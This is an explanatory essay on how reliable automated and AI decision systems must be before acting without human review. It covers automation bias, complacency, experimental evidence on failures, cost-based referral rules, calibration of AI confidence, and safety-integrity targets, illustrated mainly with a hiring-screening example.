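A person can also make a machine's results worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people working with GPT-4o were still less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

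These people did worse than the AI because they trusted it too little. Kong and colleagues estimate that they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The 2000 argument concerns complacency, where people trust a reliable machine too much. Both problems make people poor supervisors, but the remedies are different, and telling people like these to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made things worse.

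So far, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances have counted as equally bad. Suppose the recruiter reviews only the 740 proposed rejections, catching 30% of the errors and wrongly overturning 2% of the correct decisions. This saves 6 qualified people from rejection but lets through about 14 unqualified ones, a net increase of about 8 errors. The 14 still have to pass an interview, though, and the employer may think it worth interviewing them to avoid losing 6 good candidates.

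*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which seems the right test. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where the people responsible for preventing harm have no real means of doing so. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also states that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

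### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Review works better when errors make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Suppose the 2% machine flags 50 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include 15 of its 20 errors. The same mediocre reviewer, checking only those 50, catches 4 or 5 errors and makes about one correct decision wrong. That leaves roughly 16 errors, compared with 34 if the reviewer checks everything. The reviewer would probably also be more alert, since nearly a third of the flagged decisions are wrong. If the reviewer caught 90% of the errors in the flagged decisions, only about 7 errors would remain overall, including the 5 the machine didn't flag.

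Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways to divide fact-checking between people and an AI. When people saw a confident AI assessment, they were less accurate than if they had simply followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases added almost nothing.

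The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated, without testing more people, what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still send a substantial share of cases to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. However, it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

This does better than having a person watch everything, but it only works if the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues assume calibrated assessments, so that statements the AI rates 90% likely to be true are true 90% of the time. An unforeseen fault could easily break this calibration. The parser that drops employment dates would make applicants look inexperienced, and the software might reject them all with high confidence.

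### Near-perfect, or better than people?

The 2000 argument doesn't give a numerical threshold for reliability. "Very reliable" could mean close to perfect, or it could mean better than the people who do the job now. The choice matters a great deal because people make many mistakes, so a system could be more reliable than they are and still be far from perfect.

In the same year, two of the paper's three authors published a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of using each, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how good or bad each outcome would be. The rule does not require the machine to be nearly perfect.

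The two papers are compatible. The comparative rule is for choosing between a person and a machine, while the argument about rescue concerns a machine that does the work with a person as its backup. A machine can be better than a person at the job and still be a bad choice when a person has to back it up.

Waiting for near-perfect software also causes errors. Suppose the employer's recruiters get 150 of every 1,000 applications wrong and the software gets 100 wrong. While the employer waits for something better, it makes 50 extra errors per 1,000 applications, and the delay looks cautious only because nobody counts the recruiters' mistakes.

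The best-known calculation of this kind is about cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes work by two researchers at the US think tank, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared 500 possible futures. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, and they have saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the total is 580,000. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time. RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

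Kalra thought the right standard for selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between beating the average driver and being nearly perfect. If they went on sale as soon as they beat the average driver, a bad crash could turn the public against them and halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths. Much of the estimated benefit of selling them early also depends on the assumption that the cars improve faster once more of them are on the road.

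That assumption is doubtful for hiring. Unlike a crash, the rejection of a good applicant goes unnoticed, so screening software could run for years without anyone learning from its mistakes, unless the employer interviews some of the people it would have turned down.

Comparing total errors can also hide whom the errors affect. Suppose the recruiters' 150 errors are 15 false rejections and 135 false acceptances, while the software's 100 errors are 20 false rejections and 80 false acceptances. The software makes a third fewer errors but rejects five more qualified people, so the employer would be happy to switch, while qualified applicants would prefer the recruiters.

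An AI that outperforms people working alone may still not be reliable enough to decide alone, because people using its help might do better still. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a person who perfectly combines the AI's information with their own always adds something, so leaving the decision to the AI alone is never best. But if the person makes the common mistake of counting shared evidence twice, the AI should work alone once its ability passes a certain threshold. This threshold depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. The AI must be well ahead of the person if they share little information, but only has to be better if they share most of it.

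A recruiter who reads the same résumé as the software is close to the second case, so on accuracy alone the software should take over fairly soon after it outperforms the recruiter. A hiring manager who once worked with the applicant knows things that aren't in the résumé, so the software would need to be much more accurate than the manager before it made sense to stop asking for the manager's opinion.

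## What happens to human performance when automation fails?

The argument against high autonomy depends on the assumption that people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable. In 1983, Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect this.

Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display well for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy at running the plant by hand, and will have to do it just when something unusual is going wrong. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing before they take over. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that long. Bainbridge also pointed out the irony that the most successful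 automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can't compensate any further, and by then the leak may be serious.

### Complacency, bias and lost awareness

Complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people steered a simple flight simulator, managed its fuel, and had to catch any engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. People whose automation had constant reliability missed many more faults than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people had little trouble catching the faults.

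This suggests that complacency depends a lot on where people direct their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey took that view in a 2010 review. They found complacency mostly where other tasks competed for attention, in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. Paying little attention to a system that is nearly always right can be sensible when other work is urgent, but the system's rare mistakes then go unnoticed.

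Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation without adequately weighing other evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most who followed it hadn't checked properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to skip the checks.

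A few people checked everything and still followed the wrong advice. After further experiments, Manzey and colleagues suggested three ways people come to follow wrong advice. They may skip some of the checks, discount a reading that contradicts the aid, or look at the reading without taking it in. Requiring a recruiter to open every résumé would address only the first.

Automation can also mislead professionals. In Friedman and colleagues' study of a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

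Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Someone who has lost it is "out of the loop", a phrase researchers also use for the loss of manual skill. A recruiter who no longer reads applications might not know that a local factory has closed and that dozens of its experienced staff have applied. The recruiter would then see nothing wrong with a shortlist that included none of them.

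### Does more automation make failures worse?

If these mechanisms are strong, then people using a more automated system should do better while it works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the nickname with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

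The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is Wickens and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The experiments covered tasks as different as air traffic control and process control, and few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. Then they ranked the results, treating two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

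Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing each pair of ranked items. It is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. Suppose an experiment tests three systems, and after a breakdown people do best with the least automated one and equally badly with the other two. People do worse with the more automated system in two of the three pairs and equally well in the third, so tau is −0.82 after the usual correction for ties.

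These are the averages across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

A breakdown here means the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. The *p* column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if the degree of automation made no difference.

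The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for its harms. Twelve of the 16 experiments found this improvement, but only five of nine found worse performance after a breakdown. Five of 11 found less awareness, and two found more. The tests are also one-tailed, so they count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p* values to about 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

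Tau also ignores the size of an effect, so a one-second delay and a crash can count the same. But small experiments often miss real differences, which the method records as ties, so it could have understated the decline in performance as easily as overstated it.

To find the point at which the drawbacks become serious, the researchers used six of the experiments to compare systems that only helped people gather or analyse information with systems that also selected an action. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers think that people who choose their own actions stay better informed about the situation. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad recovery from a breakdown would be a serious problem. They found no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

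In the employer's case, the boundary is between software that scores applicants and software that proposes whom to reject. But the −0.90 is probably less reliable than it looks. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin.

### Wrong advice is harder to notice than a breakdown

If the employer's screening software stopped working, the recruiters would know at once and go back to reading applications. But when the software wrongly rejects somebody, the rejection looks like any other. Experiments in which automation gives wrong advice are therefore more relevant to hiring than experiments in which it breaks down.

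Crocoll and Coury published one of the earliest experiments on this question in 1990. People identified aircraft in an air-defence task with an aid that gave them either information about the aircraft's status or a recommendation. Both kinds of help worked about equally well when they were right, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from 2001, when Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots in simulated icing. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both led to more correct decisions when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit, and their performance suffered more with the aid that recommended actions. In 2007 Rovira and two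 colleagues found much the same with military command decisions.

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage the life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student approved. Only the most automated aid made students worse at taking over by hand, but complacency and automation bias were no stronger with it than with the other two.

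One possible explanation is that all three aids supplied the diagnosis, so a wrong one could mislead everybody. If so, leaving the final choice to a recruiter would give little protection against a bad score, because the recruiter would base the choice on that score.

An older experiment with the same kind of simulation even found an advantage for high automation. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them in time. People using the second aid recovered better from a breakdown, apparently because they spent longer checking its diagnoses. But the veto deadline put these people under a different kind of time pressure, and everyone improved a lot with practice, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the automation.

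### When is an imperfect aid worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 data points from 20 studies of automated alarms and other diagnostic aids. For each, they compared how well people did with and without the aid. The benefit rose roughly in a straight line with the aid's reliability, and below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than on their own.

Other work puts the crossover at about the same reliability. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe give a threshold of about 75%, based partly on the same analysis. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people tell signals from noise, but an aid with 60% reliability did not.

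Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a bad aid even when they would do better ignoring it, which could explain why the crossover exists. Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, perhaps because busy people check the aid less.

The 70% figure applies only to aids that a person can check. A pilot can look at the traffic display and a recruiter can read the résumé, so they can correct some of the aid's errors. A machine acting alone with 70% reliability would get 300 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, with nobody to correct them. These studies also compared people using an aid with people working unaided. An aid that passes the crossover is therefore better than no aid, which is a much lower standard than being good enough to work without supervision.

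People's reactions also depend on which errors the aid makes. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor inside a target while watching a display for aircraft that would come too close. An alert judged 75% of the aircraft correctly. For every 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but with it they detected conflicts more accurately and did better on the cursor task. Because it missed so few conflicts, they could safely attend to something else while it was silent.

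Even measuring the reliability of an alert can be difficult. The FAA examined software that predicts conflicts between aircraft and found that its measured accuracy could be very high or very low, depending on the method of analysis. An employer that required at least 70% reliability from a vendor would have to specify how to measure it.

### Are professionals any better?

Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that studies of professionals show no clear pattern rests mainly on the four of the 18 experiments that didn't use students. For routine performance, tau was 1 for the airline pilots in the icing experiment, 0 for a group of air traffic controllers, 0 for one group of military personnel, and −0.82 for another military group who were planning drone routes, which was not their speciality. The three experiments that measured awareness found no effect of automation on it. Small samples may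 explain some of the zeros, since one of the military experiments had just three people per condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews tested pressure relief valves in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised procedure system with four settings, from manual to highly automated. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew were supposed to close a separate block valve while dealing with other disturbances and, eventually, an automatic reactor shutdown.

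More automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the failure. Their measured awareness went up, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
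- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare the failures with.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. The added data address the concern about sample size fairly well, but not the problem with the awareness measure. The operators' own reports also remain hard to interpret, since people may dislike a system because it is new to them.

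The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. Automation often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed, as when a résumé parser feeds bad data to a good screener, so this kind of failure is worth testing. But the procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, which gave the crew a clue, whereas a screener with bad data would keep rejecting people.

Accidents also provide evidence. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that the plane was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, and the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling speed too late to prevent a crash that killed nine people. The crash shows that experienced crews can fail in the way Bainbridge described, but accident reports can't show how often they do, because a fault that the crew catches in time rarely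 leads to an investigation.

Researchers still disagree about whether situation awareness is a sound concept. In 2024, de Winter and Eisma argued that human factors and ergonomics relies on invalid concepts, citing research suggesting that measures of awareness correlate only weakly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends situation awareness against their criticism. An employer can measure directly how many of the software's errors its recruiters catch without settling this debate.

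A valve stuck in every scenario, so after the first, the nuclear crews had some reason to expect another stuck valve, an advantage most supervisors lack. People generally detect later failures better than the first, though some crews still never found the solution. In the Berlin experiments, too, seeing the aid fail affected people more than seeing it work. A recruiter gets no such warning from a false rejection, because it goes unnoticed.

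## How reliable is reliable enough for a given decision?

The formulas for residual error count mistakes but ignore what a mistake or a review costs. Adding those costs gives a rule for when a machine should act alone. Write *q* for the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, *C* for the cost of a wrong decision, *h* for the cost of a review, and *r* for the probability that the decision is still wrong after review. On average, acting alone costs *q* × *C*, and reviewing costs *h* + *r* × *C*. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

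*q* < *r* + *h* / *C*

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 5% of decisions wrong. The highest error rate at which the machine should act alone then depends on the stakes:

| Cost of an error | *h* / *C* | Limit on the machine's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 10% | 15% |
| $500 | 1% | 6% |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

When an error costs $50, saving $5 of a reviewer's time justifies using a fairly unreliable machine. At $50,000 per error, the $5 hardly matters, and the choice depends almost entirely on which process makes fewer errors. The limit on the machine's error rate therefore approaches 5%, the error rate with review, rather than zero. If the machine were wrong 4% of the time, requiring review of these expensive decisions would add about $500 to the average cost of each one.

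The limit does fall to zero if the reviewer never makes mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for AI agents, in which the agent acts only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *h* / *C*. For a $50,000 error, the rule allows an error rate of 0.01%, about 500 times stricter than the table. The paper's model defines the right answer as whatever the person prefers, so the person can't be wrong, but a recruiter can misjudge who is able to do a job.

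There is a complication when the reviewer checks the machine's own decisions, because *r* then rises and falls with *q*. Using the earlier formula for review, where the reviewer catches a share *d* of errors and spoils a share *f* of correct decisions, the rule becomes

*q* < (*f* + *h* / *C*) / (*d* + *f*)

For the mediocre reviewer, who catches 30% of errors and makes 2% of correct decisions wrong, the limit is 9.4% when an error costs $500 and 6.3% when it costs $50,000. As errors become more expensive, the limit approaches the error rate at which review stops reducing the number of errors.

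### Whose costs count?

A single *C* won't do for hiring, where the two kinds of error have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is qualified, C_FR the cost of a false rejection and C_FA the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting the applicant costs *p* × C_FR on average, and passing them costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA. The software should reject only if

*p* < C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

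Suppose that interviewing an unqualified applicant wastes $100, while rejecting a qualified one does $900 of harm, $100 to the employer and $800 to the applicant. The employer should then reject an applicant only if the chance that they are qualified is below 10%. If the employer counts only its own costs, this limit rises to 50%. If the software has no information about an applicant except that 20% of the pool is qualified, the employer should interview them when it counts all the costs but reject them when it counts only its own.

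In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general form of this threshold and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Software left at that setting gives both errors equal weight, even if nobody at the employer decided that they were equally bad.

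Cost calculations can easily leave out the people a decision affects. Elkan discusses a well-known German credit dataset that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. The table doesn't include the effect on the person who needed the loan. Elkan's objection is that it mixes baselines, since the 5 is money lost and the 1 is profit missed. This mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should approve, but it gives wrong totals when the bank compares different groups of customers.

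An employer that makes occasional, scattered mistakes could reasonably count less than the full $800. If the job goes to another applicant who is just as good, that person gains roughly what the first one lost, so applicants as a group lose less. This argument is weaker if many employers use the same software, because the same qualified people could lose every time.

Elkan allows harm to be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but an employer using the formula must still decide how many wasted interviews are as bad as one lost job. Even if the employer finds this impossible to decide, its choice of threshold implies an answer. Rejecting everyone below 25%, for example, implies that a false rejection is three times as bad as a false acceptance. Some harms probably shouldn't be traded off against benefits at all. An employer might refuse to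 use a screener that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, however much interviewing time it saves.

### Referring the doubtful cases

Applied to a machine's average error rate, the break-even rule leads to reviewing either every action or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a less extreme answer by assuming that errors spread through other unreviewed actions, so each extra unreviewed action does more harm than the last. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an isolated action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model treats all actions as alike, so any fifth would do, but it is usually better to review the ones most likely to be wrong.

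Chow (1957) worked this out for machines that read printed characters, by giving separate weights to errors, correct readings and refusals to decide. Refusing to decide became known as the reject option. The name is confusing in hiring, because an applicant whom the software "rejects" in this sense is referred to a recruiter. Chow later derived the general trade-off between errors and referrals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

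For a yes-or-no decision, let *c* be the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of an error. Chow's rule is to say yes if the probability is above 1 − *c*, say no if it is below *c*, and refer everything in between. The exact probability often doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when *c* is 0.2, the rule treats 88% and 96% the same because both are above 80%.

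The same reasoning works with unequal costs. Suppose a recruiter's careful reading costs $20 and, for simplicity, is always right. A false acceptance still costs $100.

| Cost of a false rejection | Software rejects | Recruiter decides | Software passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Above 80% |
| $900 | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 80% | Above 80% |

Including the applicant's loss in the calculation doesn't change the automatic invitations, but it eliminates most of the automatic rejections. If the recruiter made mistakes, referral would be less worthwhile and the middle band of referred applications would be narrower.

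*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons a case can be doubtful, ambiguity and novelty. An application is ambiguous if about half the people hired with similar résumés did well. It is novel if the software's training data included few like it, as when somebody applies after twenty years in a foreign navy. Novel cases are more troublesome because the software can still score them with high confidence, so the employer would need a separate check for them.

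Chow's rule gives referral a fixed penalty, but people also find some cases harder than others. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing "learning to defer", which includes the human expert's decisions in the loss function. In the break-even rule, both *q* and *r* now vary from case to case. If the software has a 20% chance of being wrong about an applicant and the recruiter has a 30% chance, the software should still decide the case.

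In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) divided photographs of the back of the eye between doctors and an algorithm to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. They estimated the algorithm's and the doctors' errors on each image, ranked the images by the difference, and gave the algorithm those where it had the greatest advantage. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of the images lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

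Part of the gain came from leaving doctors the images on which the algorithm did worst. The rest came from having several doctors judge each of those images, in the time freed by automating the others. An employer that uses automation to cut its recruiting staff would get only the first part. Raghu and colleagues also found that the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images. Automating those would make sense even for a hospital that considered a machine's error far worse than a doctor's, provided the algorithm did equally well on new patients.

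Referral also requires people with time to handle the cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies congested experts, for whom each additional case is a burden beyond the minutes it takes. An employer with limited staff could cap the number of referrals instead of estimating the burden of each one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes roughly this approach, limiting referral rates because it is often unknown how much harm errors do.

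A cap on referrals creates some pressure to guess, and so does judging the software by how many applications it handles alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system should count as having worked reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person.

### When the machine's confidence is wrong

These limits work only if the software's estimates of its chance of error are accurate. Suppose an error costs $500, for which the limit was 6%, and the software estimates a 4% chance of error on a group of cases when the true figure is 12%. It will act alone on all of them, at an average cost of $60 each, when review would have cost $30. If its estimates are too high instead, the employer pays for unnecessary reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in their model, the expected cost rises with the size of the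 bias in either direction.

They also tested eight language models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals and the moderation of online comments. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred cases to a person. Of 304 combinations of model and type of case, 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. An employer that checked only these averages would have missed that the estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

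Learning the rule for when to act is much easier than estimating the probability it depends on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly between acting and referring almost every time, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But the prompt gave the model its likely accuracy. When the researchers removed that figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

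Software that is well calibrated can also become miscalibrated when the applicants change. Elkan gives a formula for correcting its estimates. Suppose the software correctly gives an applicant a 30% chance of being qualified when 20% of the pool is qualified. If easier applications bring that share down to 5%, the same résumé should get about 8%. An employer who rejects applicants below 10% should now reject this one, even though the applicant hasn't changed. The correction assumes that only the mix of qualified and unqualified people has shifted, which the employer would have to check.

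Calibration isn't sufficient either. Software that gave every applicant in the original pool a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to refer. The software also has to give qualified applicants higher scores than unqualified ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent AI agents, but that the agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had improved on only one of the two benchmarks.

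A partial remedy is to use different thresholds for different kinds of decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the employer's software tends to underrate people, the employer might require more confidence for rejections than the formula suggests. Recruiters could check for this by reading some of the applications the software was sure about.

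### Targets based on severity

The break-even rule identifies the cheaper of two processes, but both may be unacceptable. If each error costs $50,000 and the reviewed process is wrong 5% of the time, an employer that follows the rule still loses about $2,500 per decision on average. Safety engineers usually decide first how often a given harm may happen and then design a system to meet that target.

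The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft, sets the allowed probability by how bad the failure would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
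| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, and a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

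Besides setting a probability limit, the FAA requires engineers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. The FAA also warns that a calculation is generally not enough to show that a failure is "extremely improbable", because the analysis is uncertain. Proving such a small probability by testing is even harder. An employer could apply the single-failure rule without calculating anything, by assuming that the résumé parser will break one day and making sure that this can't cause mass rejections.

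Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, or SILs, which come from the standard IEC 61508. A SIL applies to a particular safety function, such as a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure gets too high. An overview from the IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, gives the amount by which each level reduces a risk:

| Level | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
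| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the safety function, decide what frequency is tolerable, and account for any other protections. The remaining gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL) the function needs. If an accident would kill somebody about once in 10 years, a safety function that reduces the frequency by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years, and a reduction of that size falls in SIL 1.

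The method could carry over to hiring. If a fault that rejects every applicant would occur twice a year, and the employer can tolerate it once in 50 years, its frequency must fall by a factor of 100. An automatic check that halts the emails when rejections suddenly jump would therefore have to work 99 times in 100. But hiring lacks a severity scale. Pan and colleagues list the absence of agreed definitions of failure among the main problems in AI reliability, and want standard categories that include severity.

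The numbers also work better for some kinds of failure than others. Engineers can measure the failure rates of parts that wear out at random, and a backup usually helps. According to the IEC, a study of 34 incidents involving control systems traced 44% of them to the specification, and found that more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. A backup with the same specification would repeat its errors. For example, if a screener uses the wrong definition of "qualified", a second copy would reject the same people.

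### A proposal for pricing automation risk

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a Bayesian framework for estimating the expected loss from automation. The framework multiplies the probability that the system fails by the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and by the average cost of that harm. Organisations could update their estimates as they record incidents.

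In their worked example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures get through, and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. With human review, 15% get through, and the expected loss falls to $225. The review costs $100 per application, so it appears to save the lender a net $950,000 a month.

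How often a system fails is different from how often its failures reach anybody. A company can reduce the second with delays, overrides and emergency stops, without improving the model. The example's figures are assumptions, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing the framework to future work. The example's conclusion that review saves money also depends heavily on two of those assumptions. If the average harm were below about $4,800, review would cost more than it saved. The example also assumes that reviewers never change correct decisions to wrong ones. If they did this to 2% of correct decisions, and each of those mistakes also cost $50,000, the extra loss would be $970 per application and review would no longer save money.

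The $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, so it leaves out the loss to a creditworthy person who is wrongly denied a loan and never complains, just as the hiring example left out the $800.

The paper's case study shows how little one disaster can reveal about the probability of failure. In 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to the probability of failure × 0.9 × $500 million, and conclude that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives the average loss over all deployments, including those that went well, while $440 million is the loss from one that failed. If the true probability had been 1%, the average loss would have been about $4.5 million per deployment, and the firm could still have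 lost $440 million when a deployment failed.

### Rare and irreversible harm

Even a correct average can hide the risk of a very large loss. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions a year. One has a 2% chance of losing $500 on each decision, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million. Both lose $10 per decision on average, so the break-even rule doesn't distinguish between them. The first loses about $100,000 every year, which a company can budget for. The second loses nothing in about 99 years out of 100, but when it does fail it loses $10 million at once, which might be more than the company has. A test of 10,000 decisions would probably show no losses from the second system.

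For some kinds of loss, the average is hardly usable. Suppose that each time the size of a loss doubles, the chance of exceeding it halves. Losses between $1 million and $2 million then contribute as much to the average as losses between $1,000 and $2,000. Every further doubling adds the same amount again, so the average keeps growing for as long as larger losses are possible. Statisticians use the term "heavy-tailed" for distributions in which rare, extreme values matter this much. Past data is a poor guide to these distributions because the losses that matter most may not have happened yet.

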